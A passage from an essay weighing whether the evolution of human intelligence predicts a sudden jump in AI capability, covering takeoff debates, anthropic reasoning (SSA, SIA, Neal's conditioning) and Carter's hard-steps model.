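In his answer in the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky agrees that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for general ability. But he points out that natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes, carrying water and outwitting other humans, and those brains later proved able to build nuclear reactors. He argues that selection for better toolmaking could explain better tools, but not why the improvement carried over to physics. He infers that a fairly small change to an ape's brain can extend its abilities to many new fields at once. He also notes that no other primate can drive a car, even with ten times the human accident rate.

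This point about breadth is serious, and Christiano's reply doesn't fully answer it. The car example is weaker, since nobody has bred apes for driving. Breadth also doesn't show that the relevant brain change was abrupt. People had anatomically modern brains for a very long time before anyone built a reactor, and those who did relied on chemistry, metallurgy and mathematics that others had taught them. How much of the breadth comes from the brain rather than from teaching is a separate question.

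### Could developers overlook something simple?

Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, splits Christiano's reply into two questions. The first is whether simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, where a simple change is one that moderately strong selection for culture could produce in perhaps 100,000 years. The second is whether AI developers will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their systems. If such changes were available in animals but evolution didn't make them, then the late rise of humans was due to what evolution was selecting for. And if developers do pursue such changes in AI, it should avoid a similar delay and the jump that followed.

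Ngo thought the answer to the first question was yes with 50% probability, and to the second with 30%. If the reply needs both answers to be yes, and they are independent, it has only a 15% chance of being right. But Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff, because he thought an argument at this level of detail might well be about the wrong things.

One reason to doubt that apes were a simple change away from culture is that culture may not be worthwhile until copying is accurate. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first failure in a chain of learners comes after ten attempts on average. At 95% it comes after twenty, and at 99% after a hundred. Small improvements in memory or attention could then suddenly make culture much more valuable. The effect is probably smoother in practice, because skills vary in difficulty. A species might pass on fishing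 techniques long before it could pass on house-building, so the number of skills it passes on could rise gradually.

Ngo thought it slightly more likely, at 45% against 40%, that early culture would have been beneficial but evolution did not select for it. Language is useless without both a speaker and a listener, and listeners need some protection against lies. But animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite such problems, often starting among relatives. He gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that culture depends on complex mental mechanisms that take a long time to evolve.

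Developers have also overlooked useful ideas. Ngo gives the example of neural networks, which the field neglected after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. An idea discovered late can produce a larger jump than one discovered early, because computing power has grown in the meantime and the idea can use all of it at once. Developers also understand little of what happens inside a trained network, and they may train on tasks that are easy to score while hoping for abilities that are hard to score. A general ability could then appear as a by-product, much as it did in evolution.

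Developers may overlook a useful idea, but they still select for usefulness. Natural selection would have discarded a slightly more cultured ape if its culture brought it no extra offspring, whereas a developer who stumbles on a slightly more useful system will normally keep it. Developers can therefore make steady progress even if they are poor at finding ideas. For a missed idea to cause a jump, as Ngo worries, it must bring a large gain all at once, with no cruder version that already helps. AI Impacts' survey of past technology suggests that such cases are uncommon.

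### A bottleneck in passing on knowledge

Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human jump has a specific cause that AI development lacks. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when AI's abilities suddenly spread across many fields and methods of controlling it fail to keep up.

Most animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of what they learn is lost when they die. Only their genes carry much information to the next generation, and genes go through just one round of selection per generation. Pope assumes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. On this account, individual brains improved smoothly, and progress sped up sharply once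 people could pass on what they had learned.

The figure of 100,000 comes from guesses, including the guess that one adjustment to a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection. But even if culture preserved a thousand times less, it would still be about 120 times as fast.

Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste. Developers put most of their computing power into one large run and use small models to tune it. They don't run billions of steps of learning, then delete everything but a slightly better starting point. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Each new model starts from scratch, but it uses much more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, recovering the work of all the earlier models would add only 11%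 to the computing behind the newest one.

Pope concludes that evolution is no evidence for a sudden jump in AI, once we know what caused the human one and that this cause is absent in AI. He still allows for a fast takeoff, which could happen if AI systems sped up AI research or gathered their own training data much faster than human scientists can. He expects either to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture.

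Pope's explanation leaves open why humans got through the bottleneck when chimpanzees, which also learn some skills from one another, did not. Humans might have crossed a threshold in copying accuracy or abstract thought. AI may also have a bottleneck, though a milder one. Developers usually leave a released model's parameters fixed, so what it works out for one user doesn't directly improve what it can do for the next. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement suggests that poor long-term memory and an inability to keep learning may be holding AI back, and that something could "click" once developers fix this. Pope could answer that developers can already collect a model's successes and train the next one on them. Developers could measure how much learning is currently wasted.

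Yudkowsky had considered the cultural explanation ten years earlier in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He accepts that sharing knowledge may be a threshold that a species crosses only once, but doubts that humans are far beyond it. People exchange ideas slowly through speech, whereas AIs might copy complete skills from one to another. He concedes that the first 1% of sharing might bring most of the benefit, but asks why the printing press was so valuable if speech and writing had already taken us across the threshold. He admits that growth records can hardly settle the matter.

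In a comment in the AI-Foom book, Hanson adds a reason why the gap between humans and chimpanzees became so wide. Useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, so chimpanzees could not acquire the hominins' innovations. People, however, copy one another across cultures, which has limited how far any group gets ahead. Yudkowsky replied that a human could not install an AI's better algorithm. That is true, but rival AI developers could copy it, and the first developer's advantage would then be brief even if the discovery caused a jump.

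### Evidence from evolution and evidence from AI

More data about evolution could settle some of these disputes but would be nearly useless for others.

| Dispute | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Did selection for intelligence strengthen late in hominin evolution? | More dated skulls, and traces of selection in ancient and modern genomes |
| Were apes a simple change away from much richer culture? | Measurements of how accurately animals copy and teach, and simulations of selection for both |
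| Does the human advantage belong mainly to individuals or to societies? | Comparisons of people and apes on tasks that depend little on teaching |
| Will developers miss simple, powerful ideas? | The history of neglected ideas in AI, and how much performance rose when developers adopted them |
| Does AI development waste learning that a new method could save? | Accounts of how developers use computing power, and trials of systems that keep learning after release |

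Yudkowsky discusses a claim that human genetic change became a hundred times faster after farming began. Much of that speed-up could reflect adaptation to milk and wheat, or changes in skin colour, rather than intelligence. He also notes that very strong selection on brains would make it more plausible that individual humans are vastly cleverer than chimpanzees, so evidence of such selection could support Christiano's view of the timing and also Yudkowsky's view of the size of the gap.

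A complete record of hominin evolution could refute the argument that human origins predict a sharp jump in AI, for instance by revealing a long series of increasingly capable hominins under steadily strengthening selection. But even if it revealed a true threshold in ape brains, someone would still have to show that AI systems will meet the same one.

Yudkowsky would be astonished if engineers who took 80 years to build the equivalent of *Homo erectus* needed another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, because the two species share most of their brain design and evolution covered the distance between them relatively quickly. He makes one exception, for engineers who matched what *Homo erectus* could do without building anything like its brain. Today's AI systems seem to fall under that exception, since they learned language and science from human writing before they could do many things that apes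 do easily. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement itself warns that abilities which transformed human life may not be thresholds for systems that had some of them from the start.

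## Whether our own existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily

Intelligence evolved on the one planet whose history we know, which seems to obviously support the premise that it was not hard to evolve. Flight, photosynthesis and sonar also evolved here, and few people think their evolution took extreme luck. Shulman imagines a naive engineer who adds intelligence to this list and guesses that AI should be about as hard to build as sonar.

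The engineer has overlooked a selection effect. Even under Hard Intelligence, everyone who wonders how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. Our existence may still be evidence, because the two hypotheses differ in how many civilisations they imply. Under Hard Intelligence, evolution succeeds on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life, so there would be vastly fewer civilisations than under its rival, and in a small enough universe there might be none. Philosophers disagree about whether you may treat your own existence as evidence about how many observers there are. The two main positions are the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) and the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA).

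### God's Coin Toss

Shulman and Bostrom explain both principles with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person gets a separate room, with the doors numbered from 1 up, and cannot see or contact anyone else. You wake in one of the rooms knowing all this. How likely is it that the coin landed heads? Then you learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is heads now?

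Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random pick from all actual observers in your reference class. Suppose the class contains everyone God created. Before you learn your number, you know only that you are in a room, which was certain on either outcome, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. You were certain to get a number from 1 to 10 if the coin landed heads, but had a 10/1,000 chance of one if it landed tails. Learning that you have such a number therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 100 and raises the probability of heads to 100/101, or about 99%.

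Under SIA, you treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. A thousand people would be in your position after tails and only ten after heads, so you begin at 100 to 1 for tails. Your low room number then favours heads by 100 to 1, as it did under SSA, which brings you back to even odds. Strictly, this reasoning combines SIA with SSA, but Shulman and Bostrom call it SIA for short.

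| Probability that the coin landed heads | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before you learn your room number | 50% | 1% |
| After you learn that it is 10 or lower | 99% | 50% |

Either way, at one of the two stages you are very confident about how a fair coin landed. You can't stay at 50% throughout, because a low room number is a hundred times more probable if the coin landed heads.

SSA is attractive because it keeps the coin at its physical odds until you learn something about yourself. As Olle Häggström explains in *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022), people who accept SSA start with an ordinary scientific view of what the world is probably like, and only then consider where they are in it.

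Shulman motivates SIA with an example about a radio show. The host tosses a coin and phones one random number from the directory if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because the host was a hundred times as likely to call you if the coin landed tails. SIA treats existing like getting the call. The obvious difference is that you already existed before the toss and could have observed that no call came, whereas nobody could observe their own failure to exist.

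Bets give SIA some support. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, an experimenter puts Beauty to sleep and tosses a coin. She wakes once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with a drug erasing her memory of the first awakening. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, adds a bet at every awakening: she wins 2 dollars if the coin landed tails and loses 3 if it landed heads. Over many experiments she profits by accepting, since each tails brings her 4 dollars and each heads costs her 3. If she considers each bet alone, accepting makes sense if she gives heads a probability of 1/3, the answer that corresponds to SIA, but not if she gives it 1/2. But even if she gives heads 1/2, she can accept because she knows she makes the same bet twice after tails, so the example shows how she should bet more clearly than what she should believe.

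### Intelligence under SSA

If the reference class is all observers who evolved and can ask how they came to exist, the likelihood ratio is 1, and our existence is not evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. But this result depends on two further assumptions.

One assumption is that somebody would exist if Hard Intelligence were true. Neal puts the number of stars in the observable universe at about $10^{22}$. Even if each had a planet with life, the chance of a single civilisation evolving among them under Hard Intelligence would be only about one in $10^{978}$. If the observable universe were all there is, our existence would refute Hard Intelligence under SSA too. A civilisation would be likely to evolve somewhere only if there were something like $10^{1000}$ planets with life.

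The universe may well contain enough planets for intelligence to evolve somewhere even if Hard Intelligence is true. Bostrom (2002) wrote in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* that, on the theories cosmologists then favoured, the world contains infinitely many planets. If you assign a probability of $q$ to the universe being big enough, whichever hypothesis is true, then the existence of observers favours Non-hard Intelligence by a ratio of $1/q$, which is 2 when $q$ is 50% and 10 when $q$ is 10%. So an SSA user who is unsure about the size of the universe gets some evidence against Hard Intelligence, though very little of it comes from biology.

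A less extreme hypothesis doesn't require such an assumption about cosmology. If intelligence evolves on one in $10^{15}$ planets with life, and there are $10^{22}$ such planets, about ten million of them will have civilisations. The likelihood ratio is then 1 again, but an engineer who had to repeat evolution's search would need $10^{15}$ times as much computation as evolution used on one successful planet.

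The philosophers Ian Hacking and Roger White would say that a large universe doesn't make our evidence any more likely under Hard Intelligence. Hacking describes a gambler who sees a double six and concludes that there must have been many throws earlier that night. He is wrong, since earlier throws make no difference to this one. Hacking and White were discussing other universes, but we can make the same point about other planets, whose number has no effect on whether the Earth produces intelligence. If our evidence is that this particular planet produced intelligence, its probability under Hard Intelligence is one in $10^{1000}$, however large the universe is.

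Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, reply that this confuses two probabilities. Suppose two universes are labelled "One" and "Two" on the outside. Someone inside one of them can name it α but can't read its label. He may know the chance that Universe One would contain life, but that doesn't settle how confident he should have been that α would. In the idealised setting they study, SSA, SIA and a third rule all make the existence of life in our universe evidence for many universes. By the same reasoning, people convinced of Hard Intelligence should conclude from their own existence that the universe is enormous.

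The other assumption is that the reference class includes only beings that can ask the question. Suppose instead that it contains all animals, and that animals evolve on every planet with life. Creatures capable of science are then a small minority of the class on both hypotheses, but the minority is about $10^{1000}$ times smaller under Hard Intelligence. Finding yourself in that minority therefore favours Non-hard Intelligence by about $10^{1000}$ to 1. Shulman asks whether the Earth should be treated as typical of all planets or only of planets with civilisations. In his calculations he treats it as a random pick from planets with civilisations, but he leaves open whether that is right.

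### Intelligence under SIA

Under SIA, the same ratio of $10^{1000}$ comes directly from counting civilisations, and ordinary evidence can hardly outweigh it. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, even if everything else we know made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as the rival hypothesis, someone who accepted SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve.

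However, SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution of intelligence, because it counts only observers who see what we see, including a planet that took about 4.5 billion years to produce them. If intelligence evolved quickly and reliably, there would be more civilisations but fewer that arose so late. Our late arrival therefore seems to favour the hypothesis that intelligence usually takes a few billion years to evolve.

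We also see no other civilisations. If they were very common, one of them might have settled the Earth before humans evolved, or at least made itself visible. Neal calculates the resulting trade-off by a method that usually agrees with SIA. In his model, the probability that someone like you exists is

$$P = p\,e^{-fpV}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that evolution produces you if nobody interferes. The same unknown factors that make $p$ larger also make other intelligent species more common. $V$ measures how much opportunity such species have had to reach us, and $f$ is how readily they do so. $fpV$ is the expected number of these species that would have prevented your existence or made themselves known to you by now. For given $f$ and $V$, $P$ is greatest when that number is 1. Making evolution ten times easier than this reduces $P$ by a factor of about 800, because the sky would almost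 certainly not look empty, while making it ten times harder reduces $P$ by a factor of only about 4.

Intelligence could still be very common if $f$ is tiny, for instance because interstellar travel is practically impossible or civilisations destroy themselves first. The "Great Filter" is whatever stops lifeless matter from regularly turning into civilisations that spread through space, and SIA favours placing it after intelligence evolves. If you initially give such a late filter a probability of 0.1%, and the rival explanation makes civilisations like ours a billion times rarer, SIA changes the odds from 999 to 1 against the late filter to about a million to 1 in its favour.

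Shulman and Bostrom credit Katja Grace with pointing out an awkward consequence of this for AI. AI might be better than people at overcoming the obstacles to interstellar travel. If some barrier nearly always stops civilisations like ours from spreading through space, we have reason to doubt that they build AI powerful enough to overcome it. SIA could therefore support the claim that intelligence evolves easily and, combined with the absence of visible alien civilisations, count against the prospect of the most powerful kinds of AI.

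Shulman and Bostrom think another complication overrides much of this. According to the simulation argument, if computer simulations of brains can be conscious, advanced civilisations might create far more people with our observations than ever lived on real planets. Even if you initially give this scenario a small probability, SIA raises it so much that you become nearly certain you are in a simulation. The late date and empty sky you observe may then be features of the simulation rather than of the world outside it.

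In that case SIA favours worlds where civilisations are common enough to claim most of the resources suitable for computing. If intelligence evolved more often than that, there would be few additional simulated people. Intelligence could then evolve some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system, but not so rarely that most of the universe goes unused. The simulation hypothesis would also favour the view that AI is feasible, because AI would make very large simulated populations easier to create. Many readers will instead take this argument as a reason to doubt SIA.

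### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a thought experiment about a philosopher who uses it to choose between theories in physics without experimental evidence. In Neal's version, two cosmological theories fit the evidence equally well, but one implies about ten trillion intelligent species and the other about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes that the first theory is a trillion times more likely. If physicists then run an experiment that refutes it, he still believes it, because the chance that they made a mistake or committed fraud is much greater than one in a trillion.

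Neal thinks the story mixes up two cases, one where the theories describe universes of different sizes and one where the universes are the same size but have different densities of intelligent life. He finds no clear answer in the first case, partly because nobody has a good basis for deciding beforehand how probable each size is. He defends the philosopher in the second. This defence matters more here than the general dispute about cosmology, because Hard and Non-hard Intelligence differ in density.

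His example is a theory by the astronomer L. S. Marochnik that planets like the Earth form only in a narrow region of the galaxy. Suppose this region holds 1% of the stars, and the rival theory allows such planets everywhere. Someone who accepts SIA starts at 100 to 1 against Marochnik's theory, because it allows for fewer people. Finding that the Sun lies in the special region favours the theory by 100 to 1, which brings the odds back to even. Someone who accepts only SSA starts at even odds, so the same finding leaves them at 100 to 1 in favour of the theory.

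Neal then imagines a dozen intelligent plasma beings living in every star, including ours. They exist whichever theory is true. When the beings in our Sun notice people on Earth, they treat this as 100 to 1 evidence against Marochnik's theory, which made a populated planet here unlikely. When they learn that the Sun lies in the special region, they return to even odds, as the SIA user does. Neal compares them with a biologist who finds a fish in an acidic lake and wonders whether it lives only in acidic lakes. One fish can't settle the question, because it would be there on either theory.

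The star-beings could watch the Earth whether or not anyone evolved on it, so for them it is like a name from the hospital's register, and finding people there would favour Non-hard Intelligence by $10^{1000}$ to 1. If we talked to them and shared everything we knew, it would be strange if we still disagreed. An SSA user can restore agreement by including star-beings in the reference class, but then our conclusions about planets depend on how many beings live in stars. This is a strong argument for SIA, though one may doubt whether we have to agree with observers who don't exist.

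Stuart Armstrong argues on the AI Alignment Forum that, as long as the universe contains no exact duplicate of you, SIA is just Bayesian updating on the fact that you exist, and that an outsider who learned of your existence would update in the same way. But the outsider's conclusion should depend on how he learned it. If he had picked you from a list of possible people and asked whether you existed, he would have learned a lot about how crowded the world was. If he had asked to meet any actual person and been introduced to you, he would have learned only that the world was not empty. SSA and SIA disagree about which of these situations resembles our own, so the comparison with an outsider doesn't settle which principle is right.

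SIA also breaks down in infinite worlds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if you give any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like you, SIA makes you certain that you live in such a world. It contains infinitely many of these observers under both Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, so comparing the totals favours neither. Counting observers per unit of volume would restore the ratio of $10^{1000}$. But cosmologists have not agreed on how to count in infinite worlds, and Isaacs and colleagues call this "measure problem" an important open question.

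### Trouble with reference classes

SSA has consequences that are just as hard to accept. Isaacs and colleagues describe a doomsday device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying all life on Earth in 2200. If it fails, humanity will last a billion years and spread beyond the galaxy, and billions of times as many people will live. Under SSA, you would be very lucky to find yourself so early in so long a history, so you should think the device will probably go off. If its failure would mean a billion times as many people, you should put the odds that it goes off at about 1,000 to 1.

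One of Joe Carlsmith's objections to SSA, in a sequence of posts titled *SIA > SSA*, is that it implies a kind of telekinesis. Suppose the only person alive firmly intends to have a billion descendants unless a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row. The chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024. But if the coin lands any other way, he will be the first of a billion people, which is very unlikely under SSA. SSA therefore implies that he should be almost a million to 1 confident of ten heads, as if he could control the coin by planning his family. Carlsmith concludes that SIA is the better principle and defends the presumptuous philosopher.

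An SSA user can avoid the doomsday conclusion by including only people born before 2200 in the reference class, since their number is the same whether or not the device goes off. But nothing in SSA shows that this class is correct. Similarly, in God's Coin Toss, the probability of heads stays at 50% if the class contains only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms.

Bostrom, who developed SSA at length, compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior probability, on which reasonable people also differ. Neal answers that a prior expresses a belief about the world, whereas a reference class does not. This seems right for intelligence, since two people could agree on every fact about planets, brains and animals and still disagree by a factor of $10^{1000}$ because one of them counts trilobites as observers. SIA largely avoids the problem, since the weight a larger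 class gains from having more members is exactly offset by each member being a smaller part of it.

### Conditioning on everything

Neal wants to do without both principles. In his method, full non-indexical conditioning, you update on the fact that someone with all your memories exists, but not on the fact that this someone is you.

He illustrates it with an experiment on between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely beforehand. Every subject tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you update only on the fact that somebody got this sequence, 20 subjects becomes about seven times as likely as one. That is odd, because you had to get some sequence. If you instead update on the fact that somebody with all your characteristics, however trivial, got it, 20 subjects becomes 20 times as likely as one. That is the right answer, since a study with 20 places was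 20 times as likely to recruit you.

Neal's method gives nearly the same result as SIA when applied to evolution. A person with exactly your memories is extremely unlikely to arise on any given planet, so the chance that one exists somewhere is almost proportional to the number of civilisations. The method doesn't need a reference class, and it handles some cases more simply. Bacteria outnumber humans by a factor of about $10^{21}$, so SIA initially boosts the theory that bacteria are intelligent by that factor, and SSA must then cancel the boost because you turned out to be human. Under Neal's method the theory gets no boost, because intelligent bacteria wouldn't make a person with your memories any more likely.

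The method fails in a universe large enough to contain your duplicate. Neal assumes that each of the brain's $10^{11}$ neurons stores at least one bit, which allows about $10^{30{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ sets of memories. In a universe much larger than that, someone with your memories almost certainly exists whether or not intelligence evolves easily, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1. Neal suggests ignoring infinite universes for now, arguing that regions so far away should hardly affect what we conclude about our own.

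The size of the universe therefore matters to all three approaches, but at different points. The table shows the ratio by which our existence favours Non-hard over Hard Intelligence, leaving aside how late we evolved, the lack of visible alien life, and simulations.

| Planets with life in the universe | SSA, with evolved observers as the class | SIA | Neal's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | $10^{978}$ | $10^{1000}$ | $10^{1000}$ |
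| $10^{2000}$ | 1 | $10^{1000}$ | $10^{1000}$ |
| Infinitely many | 1 | undefined | 1 |

Isaacs and colleagues discuss a rule that amounts to Neal's method for questions about what the world contains, and compare it with SSA and SIA using a small example. There are three equally likely worlds. One has one person in a black room, another has one person in a white room, and the third has two people in black rooms and one in a white room. You find yourself in a black room. The probability that you are in the three-person world is 2/5 under SSA and 2/3 under SIA. Under the Neal-like rule it is 1/2, because you learn only that somebody is in a black room.

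They object that under this rule irrelevant details can change your probabilities. Suppose it is equally likely that you are alone or that one other person is in a room just like yours. Everyone then tosses a coin. Whichever way your coin lands, your probability of being alone drops from 50% to 40%, because at least one of two people is more likely to get that result than one person alone. With more tosses it approaches 33%, the answer under SIA. Neal could reply that an adult has already observed so many irrelevant details that they start out very close to 33%. That removes the shift in practice, but one may still wonder why the details should matter.

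Updating in this way also turns ordinary experiences into evidence for enormous universes. Isaacs and colleagues suppose that you give a one-in-a-million probability to a multiverse of $10^{100}$ universes, and otherwise expect just one. Then you read a 410-page book of random letters. Somebody is far more likely to read that exact text if there are more universes where it could appear, so the probability of the multiverse rises to 99.999…%, with about 94 nines after the decimal point. Reading a history of the Napoleonic Wars would be nearly as strong evidence. SIA has the same consequence, but SSA need not.

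Emily Adlam's work raises the possibility that no rule is correct. *Against Self-Location* (2024) separates two kinds of uncertainty about where you are. An example of the first, from Adlam's short essay *Questioning Self-Location*, is waking up and wondering what time it is. You woke at only one time, so each answer belongs to a different possible world, and ordinary evidence can help you choose between them. The second, pure self-locating uncertainty, arises when you know what the whole world is like but not which person in it you are. How hard intelligence is to evolve is a question about what the world is like, but SSA and SIA both approach it by dividing probability among people within a single world. If rationality doesn't dictate how to divide it, the likelihood ratio has no uniquely correct value.

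### What can count as evidence of difficulty

SSA and SIA give different results only where a development affects the number of observers. For example, finding bats favours the hypothesis that echolocation is common by 100 to 1 under both, because echolocation doesn't affect the number of observers.

Under SSA with evolved observers as the reference class, the mere fact that an event happened on our own line of descent doesn't show that it was easy. The origin of life, the eukaryotic cell, the first nervous system, the layout of the Solar System and even the laws of physics could all have been extraordinary luck. The evidence has to come from things that could have been different with observers still here, such as when each step occurred, what evolved in other lineages, and what biologists can learn directly about how a step works. Shulman says the likelihood ratios from such evidence are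 not extreme, so the answer still depends on your prior odds. Someone who starts at 100 to 1 for Hard Intelligence and finds evidence worth 10 to 1 against it will still favor it 10 to 1.

The same biological evidence is equally strong under SIA, but it has much more to overcome, and no laboratory result could outweigh a ratio of $10^{1000}$. The ratio against the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on one planet in a million is only about a million to 1, and a convincing demonstration that some step was a fluke might offset that. Discovering another civilisation would also matter greatly, since the lack of any sign of one is among the few things that keep SIA from favouring very easy evolution. Neal's method gives similar results until the universe is big enough for duplicates. Beyond that size, it treats our existence much as SSA does.

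Isaacs and colleagues write that no method for handling such evidence is settled and that every precise theory they know of faces very serious objections. A forecaster might therefore divide her confidence between SSA and SIA. Suppose she gives each 50%, starts with even odds on Hard Intelligence, and believes the universe is large enough to produce observers either way. SSA leaves Hard Intelligence at 50% and SIA reduces it almost to zero, so she ends at about 25%. Further evidence about evolution will then change her estimate almost entirely by changing the probability of Hard Intelligence under SSA.

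## What the timing of evolution says about improbable steps

Observers could have appeared early or late in the Earth's history, so the date of our arrival is evidence even for someone who accepts SSA. Evolution took about 4.5 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation, and the Earth will probably stay fit for complex life for only another billion or so. How long evolution takes depends on mutation and selection, while how long the Earth stays habitable depends mainly on how fast the Sun burns its hydrogen. Writing in 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter saw no reason why two such different processes should take about the same time.

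Carter compared the habitable window, the period during which the Earth can support intelligent life, with the time evolution would typically need to produce it if planets lasted forever. If the typical time were much shorter than the window, we should have appeared early. If the two were about equal, the timing of our appearance would be unsurprising, but it would be a coincidence that they matched. If the typical time were much longer, most planets would never produce intelligent life, and the few that did would do so within their windows, often late. Carter concluded that the typical time is probably far longer than the window, which would make intelligent life rare even on planets that suit it.

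Suppose intelligence depends on a single random event that is equally likely to happen in any year. If the average wait were 100 million years, the chance of waiting at least 4.5 billion years would be about 3 in $10^{20}$. If the average were a billion years, the chance would be about 1%. The timing gives no comparable evidence against long average waits. If the average were a trillion years, the planets where intelligence did evolve would get it at times spread almost evenly over their habitable periods, and our timing would be ordinary.

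Carter assumed that we know nothing beforehand about how long evolution typically takes. Suppose you think the average wait is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between a million and a hundred trillion years, and that the window is 5.5 billion years long. Learning when we evolved should then make you about 89% confident that the average wait exceeds 10 billion years. If your range stops at 100 billion years instead, you should be only about two-thirds confident. So the strength of the conclusion depends on the longest average wait you considered possible beforehand.

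He also treated us as a random pick from all comparable observers, which is SSA with a particular reference class. He further assumed that the Sun determines the length of the window and that the chance of success stays constant within it. The view that there were no improbable steps, because the Earth became suitable for complex life only recently, contradicts the last two assumptions.

### The hard-steps model

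Carter's argument becomes more informative if intelligence needed several lucky events in a row. A hard step is a necessary evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time is much longer than the habitable window. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compares it to throwing two sixes in succession, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

Let $\lambda$ be the chance per billion years that a step happens once it has become possible. The probability that it happens within a time $t$ is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, which is very close to $\lambda t$ when the step is hard. For two steps in order, the first must happen at some moment $s$ and the second in the time $t-s$ that remains. Adding up the possibilities gives

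$$\int_0^t \lambda_1\lambda_2(t-s)\,ds = \frac{\lambda_1\lambda_2t^2}{2}.$$

Every further step adds another power of $t$, so the probability of completing $n$ hard steps by time $t$ is approximately

$$P(t) \approx \frac{\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_n\,t^n}{n!}.$$

Observers exist only where evolution completed all the steps within the window, whose length we can call $T$. Among those planets, the fraction that had finished by time $t$ is

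$$\frac{P(t)}{P(T)} = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n.$$

The $\lambda$s cancel out, so the difficulty of the steps affects how many planets succeed but not when they succeed. For example, if each of five steps takes 100 billion years on average, about one planet in 240 million will complete them in 5.5 billion years. If each takes a trillion years, successful planets are 100,000 times rarer. Either way, the average finishing time on those planets is $nT/(n+1)$, which here is about 4.6 billion years.

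The same formula implies that an early arrival of intelligence would have been strong evidence that it evolves easily. Shulman imagines intelligence arising in the first 1% of the Earth's habitable period. Of the planets where intelligence evolves, only 1% would see it arise that early if there were one hard step, and only one in ten billion would if there were five.

We can find the spacing of the steps in a similar way. Any set of waiting times that fits into the window has a probability roughly proportional to $\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_n$, which doesn't depend on the individual times. All such sets are therefore about equally likely, and the dates of the steps are distributed like $n$ points chosen at random on a timeline. They divide it into $n+1$ intervals, counting the time left over at the end, and each interval has the same average length, $T/(n+1)$.

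### Picking five locks in an hour

This is counterintuitive, because one would expect harder steps to take longer. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) explains it with the example of someone who has an hour to open five locks, one after another, by trial and error. The locks have one to five dials, with ten numbers on each dial, and you hear only from people who opened all five.

| Lock | Average time with no limit (hours) | Average time among people who succeed (hours) |
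|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

In successful runs, the two easy locks take about as long as they normally would, while the two hardest take the same time, although one is ten times harder. Someone who spends 50 minutes on the four-dial lock will hardly ever open the last one within the hour, so almost everyone who succeeds was lucky enough to open both quickly. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even a lock that normally took a million years would take an average of between 0.2 and 0.3 hours in these runs.

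These are averages, and individual runs vary a great deal. Hanson found that the standard deviation of each time was at least 76% of its mean. *New Hard Steps Results* describes how the statistician David Aldous extended the result to steps whose chance of success grows steadily until they happen, and to evolution that can branch along many alternative routes. But Aldous warned against relying too much on simple models.

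### How many hard steps?

The time left has the same average length as the gaps between steps, so we can use it to estimate the number of steps. If the window has length $T$ and $L$ is the time left, then the number of hard steps $n$ is roughly $T/L - 1$. Carter first took the window to be the Sun's lifetime of about 10 billion years, of which nearly half had passed. That suggested one or two hard steps. Later climate models predicted that the Earth would become too hot much sooner, leaving about 1 billion years out of 6. The formula now gives five, and Carter considered anything from four to eight reasonable.

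Carter settled on five or six steps after comparing the model with the fossil record. His candidates, from a list by the palaeontologist J. William Schopf, were photosynthesising bacteria about 3.5 billion years ago, eukaryotes perhaps 2.5 billion years ago, sex 1.2 billion years ago, large animals 0.6 billion years ago, and humans. The origin of life would be a sixth, but it seems to have happened too soon after Earth became habitable to fit the pattern. Carter therefore counted it only if life began on Mars, which may have been habitable earlier, and reached Earth on meteorites.

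The match with the fossils is weaker evidence than it looks. The model predicts equal gaps only on average. With five hard steps in a 6-billion-year window, the longest of the six intervals should average nearly 2.5 billion years and the shortest about 170 million. The gaps in Carter's list are suspiciously even, all between 0.6 and 1.3 billion years, probably in part because of the choice of which transitions to count. The more recent dating of the eukaryotes' common ancestor to about 1.8 billion years ago would lengthen one gap to 1.7 billion years and shorten the next to 0.6 billion, which would fit the model just as well.

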